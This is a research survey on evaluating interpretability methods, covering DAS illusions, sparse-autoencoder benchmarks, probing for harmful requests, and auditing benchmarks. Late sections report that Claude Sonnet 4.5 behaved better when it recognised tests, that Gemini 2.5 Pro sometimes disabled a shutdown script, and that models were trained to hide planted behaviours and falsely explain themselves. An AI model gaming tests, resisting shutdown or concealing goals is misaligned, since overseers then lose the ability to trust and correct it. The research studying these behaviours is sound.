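Methods like DAS search a very large space of directions for one that changes the output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that the direction found may be one the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x*. It computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second could have an effect but is always 0, so the output depends on the input only through the third.

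If we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first and second values, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction stored the input, but the patch didn't change the third value, which normally carries the input. Instead, the patch took information about the input from the first value and used the second to change the output.

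Large models have many neuron directions that can't affect their output. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the activation that later layers read, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search the neurons of layer 8 for the signal that shows which name came first. They measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed, where 100% would leave no preference between the names. Patching the direction they found removed 46.7% of the difference, whereas patching all the layer's neurons increased it by 8%, slightly strengthening the model's preference for the right name. When they dropped the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the share removed fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

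They also found a direction that passed this check, in the residual stream (the running sum of all the layers' updates) just after the heads that produce the signal. Patching this direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, and patching it without the ineffective part removed 127.5%. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, but recommend looking for further evidence about the mechanism before trusting any patch.

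Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object first in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check can reject a correct answer. In the copying network, the third hidden value carries the signal, but when they removed its ineffective part, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which would therefore do better on the check. However, they didn't rescale what was left to length 1. With rescaling, both directions give 5, because only one combination of the three hidden values affects the output. The copying network is therefore too small for the check to work with or without rescaling, and the argument doesn't show that the check fails on GPT-2.

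Wu and colleagues' objection to the measure is stronger. Patching the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and they read this as a failure to find anything. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts, because a direction trained that way may not work for any other pair.

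The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and got nearly the same accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% among the neurons. MIB's second track has some protection against misleading directions because it scores changed answers instead of shifts in the logits, uses separate test prompts, and mostly tests places like the residual stream. The protection is weaker for the non-linear methods that now lead on several variables, because they can create an effect that the model never produces by itself in many more ways.

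### What a high score establishes

A CMD close to 0 on the hidden prompts is good evidence that a method ranks connections sensibly for that model and task, because random rankings score much worse and the method's ranking can't have been based on the test prompts. It is weaker evidence about small circuits, the ones people might be able to read. MIB weights all circuit sizes equally, so the range from 0 to 10% of the connections contributes only a tenth of the score. If a method's circuits recovered none of the behaviour with up to 5% of the connections and all of it from 10% upwards, its CMD would still be about 0.07, which is better than any score for Llama's color questions in the table above.

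A circuit submitted to MIB is a list of connections, so the score also doesn't test any explanation of what those connections do. Two researchers could submit the same list with opposite explanations and get the same score. A different circuit might also score just as well, because more than one explanation can usually pass the tests applied to circuits.

MIB can also cover only behaviours where a short answer is clearly right, the model usually gives that answer, and a matching prompt should lead to a different one. A model's tendency to flatter its user over a long conversation has no single right answer and no obvious matching prompt, so a method's rank on MIB is only indirect evidence of how well it would explain that tendency.

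## Measuring the quality of sparse autoencoder features

MIB's second track tests whether an autoencoder's latents capture a few variables that researchers chose in advance. But an autoencoder is supposed to provide a dictionary for everything that one layer of a model represents. Nobody has a list of the model's true features to check a whole dictionary against, so researchers use proxy metrics, which are scores that they hope rise and fall with the dictionary's quality.

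The oldest proxies come from the training objective. In the standard design, an autoencoder turns an activation *h* into latent values *z*, and these into a rebuilt activation *ĥ*:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

*E* and *D* are matrices of learned weights, *b* and *c* are lists of learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. Each column of *D* is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b*, and *c* to minimize the usual sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active per token, and traditionally consider a new design better if it has lower reconstruction error at the same L0.

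### Why good reconstructions can come from the wrong features

A sparse autoencoder's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it doesn't refer to the model's own features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues point out in *SAEBench* (2025) that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could reserve one for every activation it receives. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with only one active latent (an L0 of 1), without explaining anything about the model.

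Real dictionaries are too small for that, but the objective still favors some odd solutions. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" would normally activate both when a text mentions a pig. If it adds the mammal direction to the pig latent, it can leave the mammal latent off. The reconstruction is just as good and the latents are sparser, but the "mammal" latent now activates only for mammals other than pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption.

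When the number of active latents is limited, an autoencoder can also reduce its error by mixing features. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular, each has strength 1 when active, and the autoencoder may use only one latent at a time. Latents that point exactly along A and B give a squared error of 0 when one feature occurs alone and 1 when both occur. Tilting each latent 10 degrees towards the other feature raises the error for a single feature to 0.03 but lowers the error for both together to 0.66. The tilted latents have the lower average error if both features occur in more than about 8% of the inputs that contain either.

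Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. When they limited the autoencoder to an average of five active latents (an L0 of 5), the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, and every latent mixed several features. An autoencoder with exactly the right features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so anyone using the traditional comparison of error at equal sparsity would have rejected the correct autoencoder. They also proved that when L0 is too low, training moves the autoencoder away from the correct features even if it starts with them. With L0 set to 11, training recovered the features exactly.

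A latent can also include a negative amount of a feature that rarely occurs with its main feature. A latent for French poetry, for instance, might include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B detected concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which is evidence that they mix features. The evidence is indirect because the proof and the exact recovery apply only to artificial data.

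### The eight measures in SAEBench

SAEBench measures what the latents can do, as well as reconstruction and sparsity. One of its eight main measures is still about reconstruction.

Loss recovered measures how much a model's predictions worsen when researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The score compares the resulting increase in prediction loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. If the loss is normally 2.5, rises to 2.9 with the reconstructions and reaches 10.5 with zeros, the score is (10.5 − 2.9) / (10.5 − 2.5) = 0.95. Zeroing a whole layer increases the loss so much that the score can be high even when the reconstructions make the model noticeably worse.

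Automated interpretability evaluates descriptions of latents much as Heap and colleagues did, except that the judging model predicts which of 14 new texts activate the latent. Ten of the texts are random, and the latent is active on the other four. If none of the random texts activate it, a judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, so scores around 0.8 are only a modest improvement over that baseline.

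Sparse probing tests whether a concept has its own latent. To test for French, researchers pick the latent whose average activation differs most between French and other texts, and train a simple classifier on that latent alone. If the classifier identifies new French texts with high accuracy, the autoencoder has something close to a "French" latent. The benchmark has 35 tasks, which cover languages, programming languages, professions, news topics and product reviews, and repeats them with two and five latents.

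The absorption measure uses the first letters of words. A latent for "starts with S" might be active on 95% of words that start with S but not on "short", because the latent for "short" has absorbed the first-letter information. A probe trained on the model's activations finds the direction for "starts with S", and the score depends on how much of that direction comes from latents other than the main one.

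Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting a few latents can remove a bias. Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then ablate the latents most closely linked to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

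(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If the accuracies are 65% before ablation, 80% after ablation and 95% for the unbiased classifier, the score is 0.5. Ablating the right latents removes the gender signal and leaves the profession signal unchanged.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes. Researchers train one probe for each of five professions, then ablate the latents most relevant to, say, dentists. If the dentist probe loses 12 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose 3 on average, the score is 0.09.

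The last two measures change the model's answers. RAVEL edits facts, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan, and averages how well the edit works with how well it preserves everything else. The unlearning measure sets biology latents to negative values and records how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology, provided that the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on unrelated subjects.

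### Results for more than 200 autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven sparse autoencoder designs with three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity, on both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Their main finding is that gains on the usual proxies do not reliably lead to gains on the other measures. At L0 values below 100, Matryoshka autoencoders ranked fifth of the seven on loss recovered. But in the L0 range researchers typically use, they were best or nearly best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, with a lead of around 30–40% on SCR and absorption.

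Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 also had mixed effects. It generally improved loss recovered and the description scores, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. A likely reason is that larger dictionaries split general concepts into narrow ones, whereas Matryoshka training keeps the first latents general.

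These results don't settle which design is best. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia, and above an L0 of 200 the design was often no better than the others. The TopK, BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU and P-anneal designs were often hard to tell apart. In the beta version, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that standard autoencoders showed less absorption, but after they improved the training, the standard design showed the most. They think the original autoencoders scored well because many of their latents were never active.

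Calling all of the other measures practical is also a stretch, since Karvonen and colleagues themselves describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic. The Matryoshka case shows only that one set of proxies doesn't predict another, not that the newer set is closer to the truth.

### Running the same test five times

David Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited it in May 2026 in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He examined sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

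He first ran every measure five times on one fixed autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the five scores had to be noise. From this he calculated how far apart two autoencoders must score, with one run each, before the difference means anything:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
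| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.345 | 0.039 |

The threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores. This multiplier is the product of √2, because both scores being compared are noisy, and 2.78, the factor for a 95% test when the noise is estimated from five runs. On TPP with 50 latents, a second autoencoder would have to score about 0.177, nearly double the average, for one run of each to show that it was better. RAVEL and both kinds of probing with five latents are much less noisy. Averaging several runs would reduce the noise in the other measures, but a measure that gives consistent results can still be wrong.

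### Comparing the scores with known quality

Chanin used SynthSAEBench, whose artificial activations come from known features, to test whether better autoencoders score higher. He trained 35 autoencoders, with five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. He calculated the rank correlation between each measure and how closely the latents' directions matched the true features. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the autoencoders in the same order, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

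Sparse probing with 16 latents tracked true quality fairly well, with a correlation between 0.49 and 0.87 depending on the type of task. But it could not distinguish good autoencoders from very good ones. On single-feature tasks, nearly all the autoencoders exceeded 99% accuracy, although their match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP had a correlation of about zero when it ablated ten latents. Its correlation was higher, at 0.42, on control tasks about features that the autoencoders had too few latents to cover. A good measure should show no correlation on these tasks.

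Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder, or oracle, by giving it 4,096 of the true features and their exact strengths. With ten latents ablated, the oracle had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Among the trained autoencoders, the correlation between SCR and true quality was 0.65 with ten latents ablated, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so at 500 the better autoencoders tended to score worse.

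The correlation of −0.64 at 500 latents is less damaging than it looks, because Karvonen and colleagues had reported that the patterns in their results broke down at that number, and they used 20 for their main results. But they had considered their results consistent from 5 to 50 latents, and the correlation was already −0.31 at 50. The correlation for ten latents also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across Chanin's variations of the artificial data, though each variation had only five trained autoencoders.

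Even with artificial data, "true quality" can mean different things. SynthSAEBench also scores whether latents are active at the right times. On tasks about a single feature, sparse probing with 16 latents had a correlation of −0.22 with that score. Sparse probing doesn't penalize latents for being active too often, because the classifier can learn its own threshold for each latent. Chanin counted a measure as valid if it tracked either kind of quality, which is a lenient standard.

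Another check showed that the more reliable measures can miss errors in latents' decoder directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent stayed active on the same texts but added another latent's direction to the rebuilt activation. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, because these measures depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Someone who wants to find texts about a topic could therefore trust a high probing score, but the score doesn't show whether adding a latent's direction will change a model's behaviour as intended.

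### Following autoencoders through training

Chanin also took 28 snapshots of each of four very different autoencoders during training. Most measures rose as training went on, but SCR fell when 500 latents were ablated, and for both BatchTopK autoencoders it also fell when ten were ablated. TPP fell for all four autoencoders when 50 or more latents were ablated, and rose for all four when ten or fewer were.

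He treats a score that falls during training as a clear fault in the measure because he assumes that training improves an autoencoder. This is reasonable but not certain. Training could lower the reconstruction error while spreading each concept over more latents, and a test that ablates a fixed number of latents would then correctly show a decline. The oracle's low SCR score is harder to explain this way, since the oracle has exactly the right features.

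Researchers more often compare small variations of one design. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. For each of 34 scores, he split the variation into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuations between snapshots. He counted a score as reliably separating the variants if differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the total variation, which random noise would produce less than one time in a thousand.

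Only seven of the 34 scores passed. Four were basic statistics, namely three measures of how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL. The variant with one nested size per step always did best on the basic statistics, but the variant with two always did best on sae-probes with five latents.

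The scores' failure to separate the variants is a fault only if one variant is better, and nobody knows whether one is. It is safer to conclude that researchers can't use most of these scores to choose between similar autoencoders.

### Why the version with 113 datasets does best

Sae-probes was the most reliable of the measures beyond the basic statistics. Chanin points to two differences from the original sparse probing. It averages over 113 classification tasks, so an odd result on one hardly affects the score. It also tries several strengths of the penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small and chooses one by cross-validation, training on part of the data and checking the result on the rest. The score then depends less on whether one fixed setting suits a particular autoencoder.

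With one latent, the standard deviation between reruns was 0.001 for sae-probes and 0.009 for the original. With five latents, the gap was much smaller, at 0.002 against 0.003. The comparison can't show which of the two changes matters more, because sae-probes includes both. sae-probes still tests only concepts that somebody has labeled, and it also fails to detect shuffled decoders.

The audit also has limits. The tests of training snapshots used only Gemma 2 2B, and the four very different autoencoders had one training seed each. The tests against known quality relied on one kind of artificial data. These tests could not cover automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real model to intervene on. Chanin did not audit absorption or unlearning, and he acknowledges that a measure could pass all his checks and still be misleading on language models.

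This weakens the case for Matryoshka autoencoders but doesn't overturn it. Two of the five measures on which they led, SCR and TPP, now provide little evidence of quality. Their results on RAVEL and sparse probing are more reliable, and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered known features best in SynthSAEBench.

### How a noisy measure selects designs that are not better

Progress on sparse autoencoders comes from many small comparisons. A team tries a new penalty or activation function and reports a higher score, and other teams then build on that design. Chanin argues that this process works only if the scores rank designs reliably.

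Suppose a team tries ten equally good variants and runs TPP with 50 latents once on each. With a standard deviation of 0.021, the best of the ten will score about 0.032 above the average of 0.094, which would look like an improvement of a third. Noise can also hide a real improvement. A new design that truly scored 0.02 higher would still lose about one in four comparisons based on one run each. These figures include only the noise from rerunning the test, and differences between training seeds would add more.

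Having many measures makes it easier to find a favorable result. When the autoencoders in the audit were very different from one another, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. For the four Matryoshka variants it was only 0.08, so the rankings were almost independent. With four equally good variants and ten independent measures, any given variant would have about a 94% chance of ranking first on at least one measure.

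More runs and a fixed choice of measures would reduce both problems, but they can't correct a measure that favors the wrong features. Reconstruction error is very stable, but at a low L0 it is consistently lower for mixed features than for correct ones, so repeating the comparison would only make researchers more confident in the wrong design.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

For a task that people already understand, researchers can build a good dictionary by hand and see how close an autoencoder comes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The existing circuit suggested three attributes that matter: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They computed a direction for each value of each attribute.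 For example,

*u*(Mary) = average activation when Mary is the indirect object − average activation overall

Adding three such directions to the overall average rebuilds an activation. Subtracting *u*(Mary) and adding *u*(Jane) changes the indirect object from Mary to Jane. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does when researchers patch in the activation from a sentence whose indirect object is Jane.

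Makelov and colleagues applied three tests to both kinds of dictionary: whether the model can do the task with the rebuilt activations and fails without them, whether small edits change one attribute and leave the others alone, and whether the features have clear meanings. Because an autoencoder need not use the same directions as the supervised dictionary, the researchers searched for the latents whose removal or addition would bring the activation closest to the target of each edit, using at most two latents in the main comparison. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed. Without this measure, an autoencoder with one latent for every combination of names and order would appear to give perfect control, even though each edit would replace everything at once.

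In the first version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested only standard autoencoders and concluded that autoencoders gave less control than supervised dictionaries. In the final version, gated and TopK autoencoders were competitive with the supervised dictionaries, while standard ones remained markedly worse. The comparison with supervised dictionaries therefore showed both that the newer designs were better and how much room for improvement was left, which a reconstruction score can't show.

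However, Makelov and colleagues tailored the competitive autoencoders to the task by training them only on its sentences and setting the TopK ones to use three latents at a time, matching the three attributes. Standard autoencoders trained on ordinary web text did much worse. In the 2024 version, it often took edits to 32 or more of their latents to have a clear effect, and they gave about as much control as task-specific autoencoders whose decoder directions were random and fixed.

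The supervised directions also revealed a failure that the usual proxies would miss. One attention head in layer 10 uses both names, and ablating either has about the same effect on the model's preference. Yet the autoencoders consistently found latents for the indirect object and very few for the repeated name. The directions for the indirect object were slightly longer, so leaving them out would have increased reconstruction error more. When Makelov and colleagues shortened those directions, latents for the repeated name began to appear.

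The choice of attributes limits the quality of a supervised dictionary, and finding the right attributes for this task took a detailed study of the circuit. Makelov and colleagues reduced the work in two further case studies by testing a few attributes at a single place in the model, but those tasks also used templated sentences.

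## Judging methods by what they help people do

Researchers can test a method without knowing a model's true features. They use the method for a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare the results with those of the best simple alternative. If sparse autoencoders divide activations into the concepts a model uses, they should make at least some tasks easier. In early 2025, three groups tested whether they do.

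### Steering a model and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares about a dozen methods on steering, which means getting a model to bring a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers, and on detection, which means telling whether a text contains the concept. It uses 500 concepts per layer, taken from automatic descriptions of autoencoder latents, for two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Methods that learn from labeled examples are given 72 generated texts with each concept and 72 without it.

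The simplest of these methods, difference in means, computes one direction per concept:

*w* = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

A method that represents a concept as a vector *w* can detect the concept by measuring how far an activation extends along *w*, and can steer the model by adding a multiple of *w* to its activations while it generates text. An autoencoder can do both in much the same way, using the latent whose description matches the concept.

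A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the total 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

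| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu's group | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen with labeled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

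Telling the model to mention the concept worked more than five times as well as using an autoencoder. The detection scores are harder to interpret. Choosing the latent with labeled texts raised the autoencoders' score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoders usually contained a suitable latent, but the automatic descriptions had led to the wrong choice. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the result. Counting words, which requires no access to the model, scored 0.914, so a good detection score is weak evidence that a method has found the model's own representation of a concept.

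Better descriptions may also help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labeled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's score. They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right, because LoRA scored well below prompting in the original results and because needing supervision removes some of the appeal of a method that was supposed to work without labels.

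### Classifying texts under difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions that should favor autoencoders. A probe on the raw activations should do better when clean data is plentiful, because an autoencoder loses some information. But when examples are few or unreliable, a probe that chooses among the autoencoder's ready-made concepts should be less likely to learn the wrong pattern.

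They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, which sae-probes now uses. One task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half the labels, and tested probes on altered texts, such as translations. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the raw activations.

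Comparing many probes on the same test data is risky, because some will score highest by luck. Kantamneni's group therefore simulated a practitioner choosing from a set of methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only standard classifiers in the set and once with autoencoder probes added. The difference between the two scores is what the autoencoders contribute.

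With plentiful data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Scores didn't improve meaningfully when data was scarce or unbalanced either. Flipped labels or altered texts would have made the validation data misleading, so in those cases Kantamneni and colleagues compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and it did no better overall. One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English texts but only 0.64 in French texts, apparently because it had learned the English words instead of the concept.

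The most useful result from Kantamneni's group may be about baselines. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni's group used this method, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes outperformed standard probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the standard probes still used only the last token. When they were also allowed to use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

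In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. The best remaining case for autoencoders was finding faults in data. One latent drew attention to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Logistic regression could find the same errors, but the autoencoder made them much easier to notice. They add that their simpler method might miss a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most important in a dataset.

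### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to AI safety, detecting requests for help with something harmful. Their probes read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The training data included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. They tested the probes on different datasets with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected a probe on a few latents to handle this change better, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

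Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better on the new datasets, scoring about 0.999. Probes on a single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they were nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but they did noticeably worse on the new datasets. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to discard relevant information, since a linear probe on the activations they reconstructed lost only about 0.002 on familiar data but 0.04 to 0.05 on the new datasets.

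As in Kantamneni's study, the autoencoders were good at exposing bad data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before comparing the autoencoders with the linear probe. Removing them probably helped the probe too, so the scores understate how useful the autoencoders were.

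The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail. Or it may, but current autoencoders are bad at finding those concepts. Smith and colleagues say they can't tell why the autoencoders failed, and that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They made autoencoder research a lower priority because other groups had found similar failures in steering, probing and removing knowledge, and because the few clear successes involved rather contrived tasks.

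### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the same Google DeepMind team drew a broader conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but didn't know what a given improvement meant. They now recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, which they call a North Star, and then a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince you that you had come closer to the goal.

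The main example from Google DeepMind's team is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Anthropic had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind's team points out that the direction might also have contained something that caused misaligned behaviour, but doubts it.

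The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a list of math problems. The researchers examined only the model's written reasoning and behavior, not its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

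One objection to these examples is that a method can succeed without explaining anything. The direction for test recognition helped people who, by DeepMind's account, understood very little of what was happening in Sonnet. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, calls the programme "quietly broken" and argues that researchers must commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

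DeepMind replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, if one direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and researchers can check whether it does. Other researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Such tasks answer the objection, but they are difficult to choose well. In a footnote, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that the hidden-goal exercise was far from a perfect proxy. The investigators could search training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". DeepMind also warns that people who optimize too hard for a proxy task will fit its quirks. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark but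 miss real deception.

### Predicting a model that may misdescribe itself

Before the hidden-goal exercise, similar benchmarks planted trojans, hidden triggers that make an image classifier give a chosen wrong answer, and tested whether tools helped people find them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found the hidden goal, but people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. Two benchmarks from 2026 therefore use AI agents as investigators, which can repeat it as often as needed.

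In such exercises, if an investigator can get the answer just by asking the model, success with an internal tool may only reflect good questioning. To address this problem, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to secret rules. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's color and horsepower, and each rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves.

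An agent sees ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool for the same inputs. One language model proposes a rule, and a second applies it to 90 new inputs. These are the percentages of answers predicted correctly:

| What the agent also sees | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
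| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Autoencoder latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| *Search over decision trees, without an agent* | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were truthful. When they were not, gradients and RelP added roughly 3 to 5 points, while autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. RelP, a gradient-based method, had also done well on MIB. Its lead grew to about 10 points when the agent saw only three answers. On rules with four fields, every agent was right only 57–61% of the time.

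The tree search in the last row makes the gains from gradients less impressive. It takes a vote among decision trees that fit the ten answers, without using the model's internals. It did about as well as plain gradients, and nearly as well as RelP on models with false explanations. The search has the advantage of considering only trees, which is the correct form for the rule, but its score suggests that gradients partly make up for the agent's weak reasoning about ten examples. RelP was clearly better at identifying which fields the rule used, with an F1 of 78% on models without explanations, compared with 68% for the tree search and 62% for the agent with no tool.

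Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' outputs directly. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. It accounted for about 2% or less for the autoencoders and the logit lens, which turns middle-layer activations into word predictions. Those tools mostly showed what was in the model's input, while gradients showed what affected its answer.

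They also proved a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the investigator already has. If *I* is 0.005, the gain can't exceed 5 percentage points. But the limit applies to a perfect investigator, and a real one may ignore useful information or benefit from a tool that only points out what was already in the answers.

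### Tools that work alone but don't help an investigator

AuditBench shows how much the investigator matters. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either gently, by showing them only good responses, or more strongly, by also penalizing confessions.

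The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can chat with the target model and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools were all black-box. One gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. It didn't help when the agent wrote the texts itself, but the success rate rose to 58.0% when a helper model wrote many varied texts for it. With similar help, the success rate was 53.2% for making the model write the user's messages and 51.6% for supplying the first words of the model's answers.

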